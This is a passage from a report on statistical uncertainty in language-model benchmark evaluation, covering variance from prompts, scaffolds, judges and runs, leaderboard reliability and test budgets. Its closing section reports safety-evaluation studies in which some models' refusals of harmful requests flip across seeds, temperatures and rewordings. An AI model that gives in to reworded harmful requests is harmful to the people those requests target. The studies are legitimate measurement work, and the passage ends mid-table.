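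Messing's 2.7% for MMLU, by contrast, is a share of the variance of the average score. On AILuminate, the noise between repeated runs was one of the larger components for single ratings but made up less than 0.5% of the variance of the overall score. These shares also depend on the size of the test. The MMLU figure is for 200 questions and four templates, and about 90% of the variance came from terms that shrink as questions are added. With 2,000 questions, the prompt share could therefore rise to as much as 15%, even if the models were no more sensitive to the prompt.

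The smallest figure comes from Dan and colleagues, who ran three models with three scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2. They divided the variance of single pass-or-fail results as follows:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Task | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
| Scaffold | 0.29% |
| Model×scaffold | 0.36% |
| Residual | 65.0% |

Scaffolds can shift scores by a point or more even though they account for only about 0.3% of the variance. If a model solves half of its tasks, the variance of a single result is 0.25, and 0.29% of that is 0.000725. The square root is 0.027, so scaffolds would have a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The models in this study solved about 94% of the tasks, where the variance of a single result is only 0.056 and the same share gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points. That matches the spread of the three scaffolds' average scores, which were 92.2%, 94.3% and 95.2%. It is also about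 as large as the standard error of each score, which Dan and colleagues put at 0.6 to 1.4 points. Even the choice of model, which clearly matters, accounted for less than 3% of the variance.

The 12% that Wang and colleagues found for scaffolds on medical tasks is larger partly because they divided up the variance in average scores. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, instead divided up the error in ratings. They had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' students learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for 15% of the error, defined as the squared gap between a rating and the measured learning. This percentage does not directly indicate how much a benchmark score would move.

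Reporting a standard deviation in percentage points avoids most of this confusion. "Prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points" means the same thing on 500 items as on 10,000, and a reader can put it straight into the formula. To use a share of the variance, the reader also needs at least the total variance and the numbers of items, prompts and runs.

### What the existing methods cover

The width of a correct error bar depends on what the evaluator imagines changing if someone repeated the test. For the hypothetical model with 500 items, one prompt and one run, there are four cases:

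| What changes in a repetition | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Only the randomness of the run | 1.1 points |
| The run and the items | 2.2 points |
| The run and the prompt | 2.4 points |
| The run, the items and the prompt | 3.0 points |

Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, built an interval for the first case. They ran models up to 30 times on questions about compass directions and calculated

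average score ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/n′),

where s is the standard deviation between runs, n is the number of runs so far, n′ is the number of future runs and t is a multiplier of about 2 when there are many runs. The result is a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the average of the future runs. On a benchmark of 5,760 questions, most models needed four runs or fewer to bring its width below one point.

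The same study shows that such an interval leaves out much of the variation in scores. Setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the random seed raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the large benchmark from 55% to 59%, a change several times the width of the interval. Blackwell and colleagues note that they did not study prompt wording.

Miller covers the second case, in which the items change as well. When items come in related groups, or clusters, he corrects the ordinary standard error with

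SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where s̄ is the average score and the sum runs over all pairs of different items i and j in the same cluster. If a model tends to get all the questions about one passage right or all of them wrong, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, a reading test with only a few questions per passage, it rose from 0.46 to 0.51.

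The formula has no term for the prompt, but an evaluator who spreads several prompts over the items can treat each prompt as a cluster. In the example with eight prompts, the average for one prompt has a variance of 0.0004 + 0.24/62.5, or 0.00424. Dividing by eight gives 0.00053, which equals the full variance worked out above. The cluster correction would therefore include the prompt effect, though the estimate is rough with only eight clusters. A test with a single prompt contains no variation between prompts, so no correction can recover it. All items then fall into one cluster, the deviations from the average sum to zero, and the formula gives a standard error of practically zero.

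NIST's February 2026 report on statistical models, AI 800-3, gives intervals for both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Intervals for benchmark accuracy account only for the randomness of the run, while those for generalized accuracy also account for the choice of items. NIST's summary of the report, *New Report*, illustrates the difference with results from 22 models on three benchmarks.

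NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the *generalized linear mixed model*. Instead of adding effects to the score itself, it adds them to the log odds of success:

log(p/(1 − p)) = model's ability + item effect.

Here p is the probability that the model solves the item. On this scale, p stays between 0% and 100% however large an effect is. The method produced narrower intervals than the simpler methods, but it requires assumptions about how the item effects are distributed.

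The statistical model also estimates each question's difficulty and divides the variance into a part between questions and a part within them. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests, but the variance divided differently. On word problems about tables, results were fairly consistent for each question but differed a good deal between questions. On judging whether logical arguments are valid, results differed less between questions and were less consistent for each one. More runs per question would therefore help more on the second task. Neither part includes the effect of a prompt that stayed the same throughout, so the prompt needs its own term here too.

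The choice of scale can change each factor's share of the variance. When Messing refitted his MMLU model on the log-odds scale, the prompt terms' share rose from 2.7% to 6.1%, although items remained by far the largest source of variance.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

HiBayES, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), can also fit such models. It is designed for evaluations with several levels, such as runs within items, items within subjects and subjects within a benchmark. Prompts and scaffolds can be included as further factors.

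A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what values are plausible before the data come in. The data turn the prior into a *posterior* distribution. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. In a hierarchical model, the groups also inform one another, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. The estimate for each group is a weighted average of the group's own result and the overall average, and the weight on its own result is roughly

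σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within/n),

where n is the number of items in the group.

Suppose an agent solves 9 of 10 tasks in one subject, while its average over many subjects is 60% and subjects typically differ from that average by 10 points. With a variance of 0.24 within the subject, the weight on the subject's own score is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.024), or 29%. The estimate for this subject is then about 69%, because ten tasks are weak evidence that the agent does so much better in it than in others. If the agent had solved 90 of 100 tasks, the weight would be 81% and the estimate 84%.

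Luettgau and colleagues argue that this makes their method suitable for agent tests, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars and there may be fewer than 20 results per group. They criticize Miller's approach for relying on large samples, which is a fair objection to using it on ten tasks. They also object that it assumes normally distributed data. This is less convincing for a benchmark with hundreds of items, because Miller's formulas need only the average to be roughly normal, not the individual results, and the average of that many right-or-wrong marks usually is.

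An example from Luettgau and colleagues shows both the appeal of the method and the influence of the prior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, while the hierarchical model estimates overall performance at about 65%. Luettgau and colleagues describe the higher figure as an overestimate, but it is more accurate to call the two figures different estimands. The 78% figure gives each question equal weight, and the 65% figure gives each subject equal weight. A plain average of the two subject scores also comes to about 65%.

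The uncertainty of that overall figure is harder to judge. The published model's prior assumes that subjects typically fall within about 5 points of their common average when that average is near 50%, but the two subjects were 37 points apart. Two subjects provide very little information about how much subjects vary in general, so the prior strongly affects the width of the interval. The package's documentation recommends checking priors by simulating data from them, which would have been useful here.

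Partial pooling seems to help with small samples. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper whose models are part of the HiBayES package, compared it with three alternatives. The closest competitor resampled whole clusters of results at random and recalculated the score each time. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. However, stable estimates aren't necessarily accurate, because a strong prior would keep them steady even if the prior were wrong.

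*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a software library that uses conventional confidence intervals for small evaluations instead of Bayesian methods. But the paper says that Bayesian methods have advantages in small studies, and it describes a Bayesian version as a promising next step. Whether the statistical model has a term for prompts and scaffolds, and whether the data contain more than one of each, matters more for including them in an error bar than the choice between conventional and Bayesian methods.

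### Total evaluation error and its coverage test

Messing's version, *total evaluation error*, extends the variance model from the start of this section to judges, temperatures and the main interactions. He treats items and prompts as random samples, but treats temperatures and judges as fixed because evaluators choose them deliberately. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the total variance.

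Messing checked the intervals on his sample of Chatbot Arena matches, with language models judging in place of people. Three judges scored every match with each of five prompts, and he treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. He then drew samples of different sizes from these matches and calculated an ordinary 95% interval from one judge's scores with one prompt.

With 100 matches, the ordinary intervals had reasonable coverage. With 2,000, they contained the true value only 78% of the time. If the errors were roughly normal, the real error was about 1.6 times the stated error. The extra matches had narrowed the interval around the result for one judge with one prompt, which differs from the average of all 15. The total-evaluation-error intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time at every sample size.

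This is good evidence that the ordinary interval fails in the way the formula predicts, but weaker evidence that the new interval has the right width. The true value was the average over the three judges and five prompts that Messing had tested, whereas his interval also allows for untested judges and prompts. It is therefore wider than this target requires, and its coverage reached 99–100% in some of his simulations with a fixed panel. Messing notes that someone interested only in those 15 combinations should hold them fixed and let only the matches vary.

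The effect is smaller where prompts matter less. In a similar test on MMLU, where the true value was accuracy according to the answer key, ordinary intervals contained that value 91% and 93% of the time at the two smallest budgets. The new intervals contained it at least 97% of the time.

An error bar based on several judges' ratings covers variation between the judges but not mistakes they share, so similar judges can produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. In Hardy and Kim's study of school lessons, the models' ratings agreed with one another much more than with those of human experts, and combining several models made their ratings match student learning less well.

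### Too few settings, chosen by hand

A handful of settings gives a very poor estimate of a variance component. Suppose the scores under several scaffolds have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the scaffolds are a random sample from a normal distribution and the noise in each score is negligible, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is as follows.

| Number of scaffolds | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
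|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 to 96 points |
| 3 | 1.6 to 19 points |
| 8 | 2.0 to 6.1 points |
| 30 | 2.4 to 4.0 points |

Data from two or three scaffolds rule out few values for the scaffold component. Many agent studies, including the one by Dan and colleagues, use no more than three, so their estimates of this component could be far from the value for scaffolds in general.

The usual multiplier of 1.96 also assumes that the evaluator knows the variance. When most of the uncertainty comes from three judges or scaffolds, the correct multiplier is about 4.3. Messing's AILuminate interval uses 1.96, although differences between three judges are its largest source of uncertainty, so it is probably too narrow for generalizing to new judges. A Bayesian model can do better by ruling out absurd values in advance, such as a standard deviation of 96 points. But with so few settings, the result will depend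 heavily on the prior, so the evaluator should show how it changes under a different one.

Testing more settings does not help if they are unrepresentative. An evaluator who writes eight templates in an afternoon will probably write them all in the same style, and the prompt component will be too small. In Brittlebench the component is too large, because the researchers chose typos and stray characters to find out what breaks a model. Paraphrases from one language model share that model's typical phrasing. The scaffolds in a study tend to be popular, free and easy to install, and no list exists from which to draw a random sample.

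The component therefore describes settings like the ones in the test, and the evaluator should say how those settings were chosen. Messing similarly recommends his method as a diagnostic tool and warns against applying it mechanically. For prompts, the evaluator can improve the sample by collecting templates from several people or from published evaluations. For scaffolds, there may be too few reasonable candidates to treat as a sample.

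### Showing the result under each setting

If a factor cannot be treated as random, the evaluator can report one score per setting, as in the table for the open model Inkling on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The intervals in the table cover the choice of tasks and the randomness of a single attempt. Dan and colleagues published the first interval, and the other two were calculated with the same method.

| Scaffold | Score | 95% interval |
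|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 89.9% | 87.3% to 92.0% |
| Pi | 84.1% | 81.1% to 86.7% |
| OpenCode | 91.6% | 89.2% to 93.5% |

The alternative is to average the three scores and treat the scaffolds as a random sample. The average is 88.5%, and with the multiplier of 4.3 its interval runs from about 79% to 98%, before accounting for the choice of tasks. That width correctly reflects how little we can learn about all other scaffolds from three, but it makes the interval nearly useless. The table is more informative than the average because it shows that a company that needs a success rate of at least 87% could use Inkling with mini-swe-agent or OpenCode but should avoid Pi.

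The same treatment suits temperature, reasoning effort, token budgets and scoring methods. It also suits small panels of judges, particularly when one judge is much stricter than the rest.

Both approaches can appear in one table. An evaluator might run a benchmark with two scaffolds and spread eight prompts over the items for each scaffold. The table would have a row for each scaffold, and the error bar in each row would cover items, prompts and runs. With the components from the worked example, each score on 500 items would have a standard error of 2.3 points. The evaluator can then state in the caption that the interval covers new items and new prompts of the same kind, with the given scaffold, temperature and budget.

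## Can more testing settle which model is better?

The error bar on a single score is often wider than it needs to be for comparing two models, because part of the error affects both models alike. If a clumsy scaffold lowers every model's score by 5 points, model A falls from 60% to 55% and model B from 56% to 51%, so A still leads by 4 points. But if another scaffold has an editing tool that raises A's score by 3 points and doesn't help B, A's lead grows to 7 points.

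### What cancels in a paired comparison

In a *paired comparison*, the evaluator runs both models on the same items under the same settings and analyses the differences between their scores on each item. Any effect that hard items, an awkward template or a tight time limit has on both models equally then cancels out. If one of these factors affects one model more than the other, that difference remains in the gap between their scores. If each model runs in its own developer's scaffold, item difficulty still cancels out, but the gap also includes the full difference between the scaffolds.

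Take two hypothetical models on 500 items. Both solve 270 of them, only A solves 40, only B solves 20, and neither solves the other 170. A scores 62% and B scores 58%. If the evaluator treated the two scores as independent, the standard error of the 4-point gap would be 3.1 points, and its 95% interval would run from −2.1 to 10.1. The paired formula is

standard error = √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n,

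where a and b are the numbers of items that only A and only B solved, and n is the total number of items. It gives 1.5 points and an interval from 1.0 to 7.0. The same answers now show that A is ahead.

This interval accounts for the choice of items and the randomness of one run, but not for the possibility that the template or scaffold suits A better than B, because that advantage is present throughout the test.

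### Neighbouring models on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Messing found that the interaction between model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models are compared under one scaffold, each model's score is shifted by its own interaction with that scaffold. If the two shifts are independent, their variances add, and the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √(3.5² + 3.5²), or 4.95 points. The 95% margin from this source alone is 1.96 × 4.95, or about 9.7 points either way.

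Running ten times as many tasks under the same scaffold would not change that margin. Running both models under three scaffolds would cut it to 5.6 points, and running them under six would cut it to 4.0.

The leaderboard ranks 17 models, and its published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbours. Those intervals cover only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Messing's wider intervals, which also cover the choice of tasks and the interaction with the scaffold, overlapped for all 16 pairs. Scaffolds are therefore responsible for only part of the drop from 4 separated pairs to none.

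Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good. Neighbours on a leaderboard are the hardest pairs to separate, and a model with a 20-point lead would probably stay ahead under most scaffolds. The 9.7 points from scaffold choice matter for claims about the models in general, but someone who will use the leaderboard's own scaffold needs to allow only for variation between tasks and runs.

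### How reliable are agent leaderboards?

Hardy and colleagues studied whole rankings instead of pairs. Their reliability coefficient is

reliability = variance of lasting differences / (variance of lasting differences + error variance).

Lasting differences are those that would persist under new tasks and, for some claims, new scaffolds. The error variance includes only variation that can change the models' order, so it excludes the effect of a scaffold that lowers every model's score equally. The coefficient ranges from 0, when the ranking is entirely error, to 1, when it contains no error. It equals the squared correlation between the measured scores and the scores that unlimited testing under all relevant conditions would give.

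Suppose the models on a leaderboard have true scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. They all run under one scaffold, which helps some models more than others and so adds an error with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. There are enough tasks to make other errors negligible. Reliability is then 100/(100 + 12.25), or 0.89. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, reliability falls to 9/(9 + 12.25), or 0.42. The scaffold adds as much error as before, but the models are harder to tell apart because their true scores are closer together. As Hardy and colleagues point out, low reliability can therefore mean that the models are similar, and a benchmark that once ranked models well may fail to rank today's best ones.

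Their data cover 22 benchmarks. Nine come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and include 29,923 attempts by 54 models under 13 scaffolds, with each level of reasoning effort counted as a separate model. The other 13 come from Harbor-Index, a collection of 82 difficult agent tasks. These 13 benchmarks have too few tasks for separate estimates, so the researchers used them only to check a pooled analysis.

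For N tasks and S scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_task×model/N + σ²_model×scaffold/S + σ²_residual/(NS)).

When the aim is to rank model–scaffold systems, the variance due to scaffolds and to the model–scaffold interaction moves into the numerator. Only the task-related terms still count as error, and adding tasks shrinks them. The table lists the estimates for the nine benchmarks.

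| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
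| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10, which is the gain on τ-bench Airline. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, the gain would be 0.005.

The researchers also estimated how well two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree about the models on the same tasks, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers. The 95% intervals were wide, from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. The Online-Mind2Web data are therefore consistent with anything from almost no agreement to a moderate amount.

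The low figures for models warrant some caution. On USACO, a set of programming competition problems, the data contain 13 models but only 14 model–scaffold pairs, so only one model ran under both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two models did. These benchmarks provide very little direct evidence about which models suit which scaffolds, so the estimates rely heavily on the statistical model's prior.

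A joint analysis of all nine benchmarks implies a reliability of about 0.79 for ranking models on a typical benchmark with 100 tasks and two scaffolds. The median of the separate estimates in the table is only 0.54, but some of those estimates may be too low because they are based on little data. The joint analysis isn't conclusive either, because it assumes that effects have similar sizes on every benchmark.

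The results also depend on which scaffolds are compared. Most benchmarks in the data pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark, and such pairs can produce very large gaps, such as the 34-point differences on SWE-bench Verified Mini. Two established coding scaffolds would probably give more consistent model rankings.

Hardy and colleagues calculated the coefficients on the log-odds scale, where a change from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as one from 33% to 50%. Every model scored below 10% on SciCode, and the benchmark's reliability is much lower when they use ordinary percentages. A ranking can also be reliable when the scores are not, because a shift that affects every model equally changes their scores but not their order. For several of the nine benchmarks, the reliability of the scores stayed near zero however many tasks the researchers assumed. That is a problem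 for anyone who wants to know whether a model exceeds a fixed threshold.

### How to divide a test budget

An evaluator can use a small pilot to decide which kind of testing to add next, by entering the pilot's variance components into the variance formula for several possible designs. The next test should target the largest term that the evaluator can reduce at a reasonable cost.

Suppose an evaluator compares two models and finds the same 3.5-point interaction with scaffolds as on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On a single task, the difference between the models' scores has a variance of 0.2, roughly what we would see if they got different results on a fifth of the tasks. Half of this variance persists across runs because some tasks suit one model better, and the other half is random variation between runs. With 89 tasks, one scaffold and one run, the 95% margin for the difference is 13.4 points.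 The table shows what happens if the evaluator triples the number of attempts to 267 per model.

| Design | 95% margin for the difference |
|---|---|
| 89 tasks, one scaffold, three runs each | ±12.3 points |
| 267 tasks, one scaffold | ±11.1 points |
| 89 tasks, each under three scaffolds | ±9.4 points |
| 267 tasks, a third of them under each of three scaffolds | ±7.8 points |

Reruns help least because they reduce only the random part. The last design reduces every term, provided that both models use the same scaffold on each task, but it requires 178 new tasks. If nobody can write them, the best choice is to run the existing tasks under more scaffolds.

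Messing tested this kind of planning on 200 MMLU questions, comparing three ways to use a fixed number of API calls:

- one prompt, with each question asked three times
- one prompt, with each question asked once, which covers more questions
- a planned allocation that used a 30-question pilot to choose between more questions, more prompts and more runs.

Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the pilot, so the planned allocation used the remaining 170 questions before adding any prompts. Messing then compared each estimate with the accuracy calculated from the answer key. Asking every question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from the planned allocation. At larger budgets, the planned allocation also had about half the error of asking each question once.

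The second gain, which appears in the study's summary, depends on the limit of 200 questions. Until the questions ran out, planning led to the same choice as just asking more of them. The full MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so most evaluators could have kept adding more.

Adding items is the right choice when item-related terms account for most of the variance and new items are available, as on MMLU. Comparing two models needs a separate check, because an item's difficulty cancels out when both models answer it. On MMLU, the interaction between items and models still made up 10.5% of the variance, compared with 2.7% for all the prompt terms together after averaging over four prompts. Adding items would therefore remain a good choice even for comparing models. On a benchmark whose judges disagree, adding another judge may help more.

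A small pilot can be enough to guide the design of an evaluation. Messing found that one pointed to the same kinds of changes as a full run eight times its size. In his main simulations, the method always identified the most useful change, although he generated the data from the same type of statistical model that he then fitted. A pilot with two or three scaffolds can reveal a large interaction, but it can't measure one accurately enough to justify fine-tuning the design.

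### Several benchmarks instead of one

If the claim is about agentic tasks in general, each benchmark becomes another source of error, because some models suit some benchmarks. In their joint analysis, Hardy and colleagues estimated these standard deviations on the log-odds scale:

- 0.78 for lasting differences between models
- 0.52 for the interaction between model and benchmark
- 0.36 for the interaction between model and scaffold
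- 0.55 for the interaction between all three.

The reliability formula divides the variance of the model–benchmark interaction by the number of benchmarks, the variance of the model–scaffold interaction by the number of scaffolds, and the variance of the three-way interaction by both numbers. Entering the estimates, along with the task-related terms, gives the following results.

| Design | Reliability for ranking models |
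|---|---|
| One benchmark, 1,000 tasks, one scaffold | 0.46 |
| One benchmark, unlimited tasks, one scaffold | 0.46 |
| One benchmark, 1,000 tasks, two scaffolds | 0.55 |
| Nine benchmarks, 126 tasks in all, one scaffold | 0.73 |
| Nine benchmarks, 1,000 tasks in all, one scaffold | 0.76 |
| Nine benchmarks, 1,000 tasks in all, two scaffolds | 0.84 |

These figures use only the central estimates, so they differ slightly from the published projections. In those projections, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks raises reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. A test with 126 tasks from nine benchmarks is far more reliable than one with unlimited tasks from a single benchmark.

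The full set of runs on the nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues project that running an equal number of tasks from each benchmark would achieve similar reliability for about $19,000. With 14 tasks per benchmark, the cost falls to $8,144, 83% less than the full set, and reliability is about 0.71.

They checked the projection by drawing random subsets of tasks 500 times. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the ranking correlated at 0.93 on average with the full ranking, and the same model came first in 83% of the draws, but models moved four places on average. With 30 tasks, the correlation was 0.98 and the top model stayed the same 99% of the time, at a saving of 63%. The check favors the smaller subsets because their rankings come from the same runs as the full ranking and share any error caused by the scaffolds.

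Testing on a wider range of benchmarks helps only if the claim is about which model is better in general. A company choosing a coding assistant gains little from tests of airline customer service, even if they improve a general ranking. Some benchmarks also add more to reliability than others. When the researchers removed each benchmark in turn, reliability fell most without CORE-Bench Hard, so nine benchmarks that each contributed less might not have reached a reliability of 0.75.

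### Estimating scores for 100 templates

Comparing two models across many prompt templates also takes many answers. An average MMLU subject has about 250 questions, so running 100 templates on all of them takes 25,000 answers per model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the distribution of the 100 scores from about 500 answers, as many as two ordinary evaluations take. That is only about five answers per template, which gives each template's score a standard error of about 22 points, too large for the score to be useful on its own.

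PromptEval combines information from all the templates and questions in four steps:

1. Choose template–question pairs at random, so that every template gets about the same number of questions and every question about the same number of templates.
2. Run the model on these pairs and fit the formula log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − β, where p is the probability of a correct answer, θ describes how good the template is and β how hard the question is.
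3. Calculate each template's score from its real marks on the questions it received and the predicted probabilities for all the others.
4. Sort the 100 estimated scores and read off the median or any other percentile.

If a template gets three of its five questions right, and those five were hard under every other template, its estimated score will be well above 60%. The researchers also tried versions that predict θ from features of the template, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its meaning, so that results from one template also help estimate the scores of similar templates.

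Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on three collections of tasks for which they had every template's results on every question. All versions of the method generally estimated the distribution of scores much better than a simple average of each template's few graded answers. For most versions, 200 answers were enough to estimate the median accurately. The 5th and 95th percentiles, which describe a user with a poor prompt and an expert with a very good one, usually needed more.

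The method's formula has no interaction between templates and questions, so it assumes that a better template raises the log odds of success equally on every question. If one template helps with algebra and another with geometry, the predictions for unseen questions will be inaccurate. The proof that the estimates approach the true values also assumes that the formula is correct and that the numbers of templates and questions both grow without limit. The results apply only to the templates that the evaluator supplied.

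To estimate the average score over templates, an evaluator can distribute the templates across the questions and doesn't need a statistical model. PromptEval is useful for estimating the spread and percentiles of scores across templates. When comparing two models, it makes sense to give both the same template–question pairs, so that the effect of which pairs were sampled largely cancels.

In the full data for 15 open models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest MMLU average with all 100 templates, so more testing was not needed to find the best model in that group. Scores within single subjects were much less stable, and most models had an average gap of around 10 points between their best and worst templates. Rankings also became less stable when a judge marked the answers. Among four models of similar strength, the order changed under 36% of the judge's prompts.

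### How many runs does a small difference need?

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times to run two agents on SWE-bench Verified to detect a real difference between them. If each agent's score has a standard deviation of σ between runs and the true difference is Δ, the number of runs per agent is

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)², rounded up.

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning it will detect a real difference of size Δ four times out of five. The three standard deviations in the table are the lowest, median and highest the researchers observed.

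| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

Detecting a 2-point difference therefore takes nine runs of each agent at the median standard deviation, or 4,500 attempts per agent on the 500 tasks. Raising the power to 95% takes 15 runs. The number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting half the difference takes four times as many.

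These numbers account only for noise between runs on the same 500 tasks with the same scaffolds. Nine runs can show that one agent does better on SWE-bench Verified, but showing the same for similar programming tasks in general also requires a large enough sample of tasks. Suppose the difference between two agents' chances of success varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. By the same reasoning, detecting an average difference of 2 points would take (2.8 × 30/2)², or about 1,760 tasks, even with unlimited runs of each.

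The number of scaffolds tested also limits what an evaluator can conclude about the underlying models. With the 3.5-point interaction from Terminal-Bench 2.0, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 4.95 points from one scaffold to another. Detecting a 2-point difference would then take (2.8 × 4.95/2)², or about 48 scaffolds, no matter how many tasks and runs the evaluator used. Few fields have 48 reasonable scaffolds to choose from. The evaluator can still find out which model does better in one named scaffold, which is more useful to many buyers.

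## What uncertainty do safety evaluations report, and what do they omit?

Some safety evaluations test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it has dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Developers and governments use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs, so they have to know which sources of error a reported uncertainty interval covers.

### Ratings of safe and unsafe responses

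Judges often disagree about what counts as a safe response. In Messing's analysis of the AILuminate benchmark, disagreement among the three judge models accounted for nearly three-quarters of the variance in the overall safety score, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

Messing then projected the standard error for other designs. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut it by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the one-judge, one-prompt design. Without spending more, an evaluator could lower the standard error by 9% by having more judges rate fewer responses.

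The small share for wording reflects only changes to the judges' instructions, because Messing collected each model's responses once and varied nothing else. Rewording the users' requests might have changed the models' responses, but the experiment didn't test this.

Even the judges' instructions mattered more than their 0.5% share of the variance suggests, because that share includes only shifts common to all the judges. If a new wording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, the effect counts toward the prompt×judge interaction, which accounted for 12.4%. The published shares appear to be for a design with five prompts and three judges. With one prompt and one judge, the prompt×judge term would be 15 times as large and the judge and item×judge terms three times as large, so prompt×judge would make up nearly half of the variance. The same assumptions reproduce the 49% saving,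 which suggests they are right.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) also found that changing a single judge's instructions had large effects on harmfulness ratings. Claude Sonnet rated responses from six models using 12 prompts. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it rated harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Rewording a prompt while keeping its structure and framing changed a model's rate by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

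Since version 1.2, AILuminate has used a single evaluator that always gives the same response the same rating. This removes the noise between repeated ratings, which was already a tiny part of the variance in Messing's analysis. But if the evaluator is too lenient, repeating the test will reproduce the error exactly.

### Refusals across repeated runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks. Each model received every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose label was not the same across all five seeds.

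| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The average rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at 1.0. Across all 20 runs, the label changed for 18–28% of requests, depending on the model. These figures increase with the number of runs, and they don't measure how much the overall refusal rate would vary, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

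Many of the changes were between refusal and partial help. Across all 20 runs, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label under the three-way scoring. This fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal and to 17.8% when he counted it as compliance. The judge also caused some changes. Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests at temperature 0, but for 9 of those requests the judge did not give all five the same label.

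Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. For Llama-3.1-8B, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Most of the unstable requests were for copyrighted text, so the overall figure is a poor measure of how consistently the model refuses more dangerous requests. Larger models may behave differently.

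### Refusals across wordings

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) kept the temperature at 0 and gave five models 370 harmful requests, worded in a standard form and four other forms. A judge assessed whether each response provided useful help with the harmful aim, and a person who labelled 185 of the responses largely agreed with it. The table gives the share of requests that received an unsafe response.

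| Model | Standard form | Average of the five forms | At least one of the five forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
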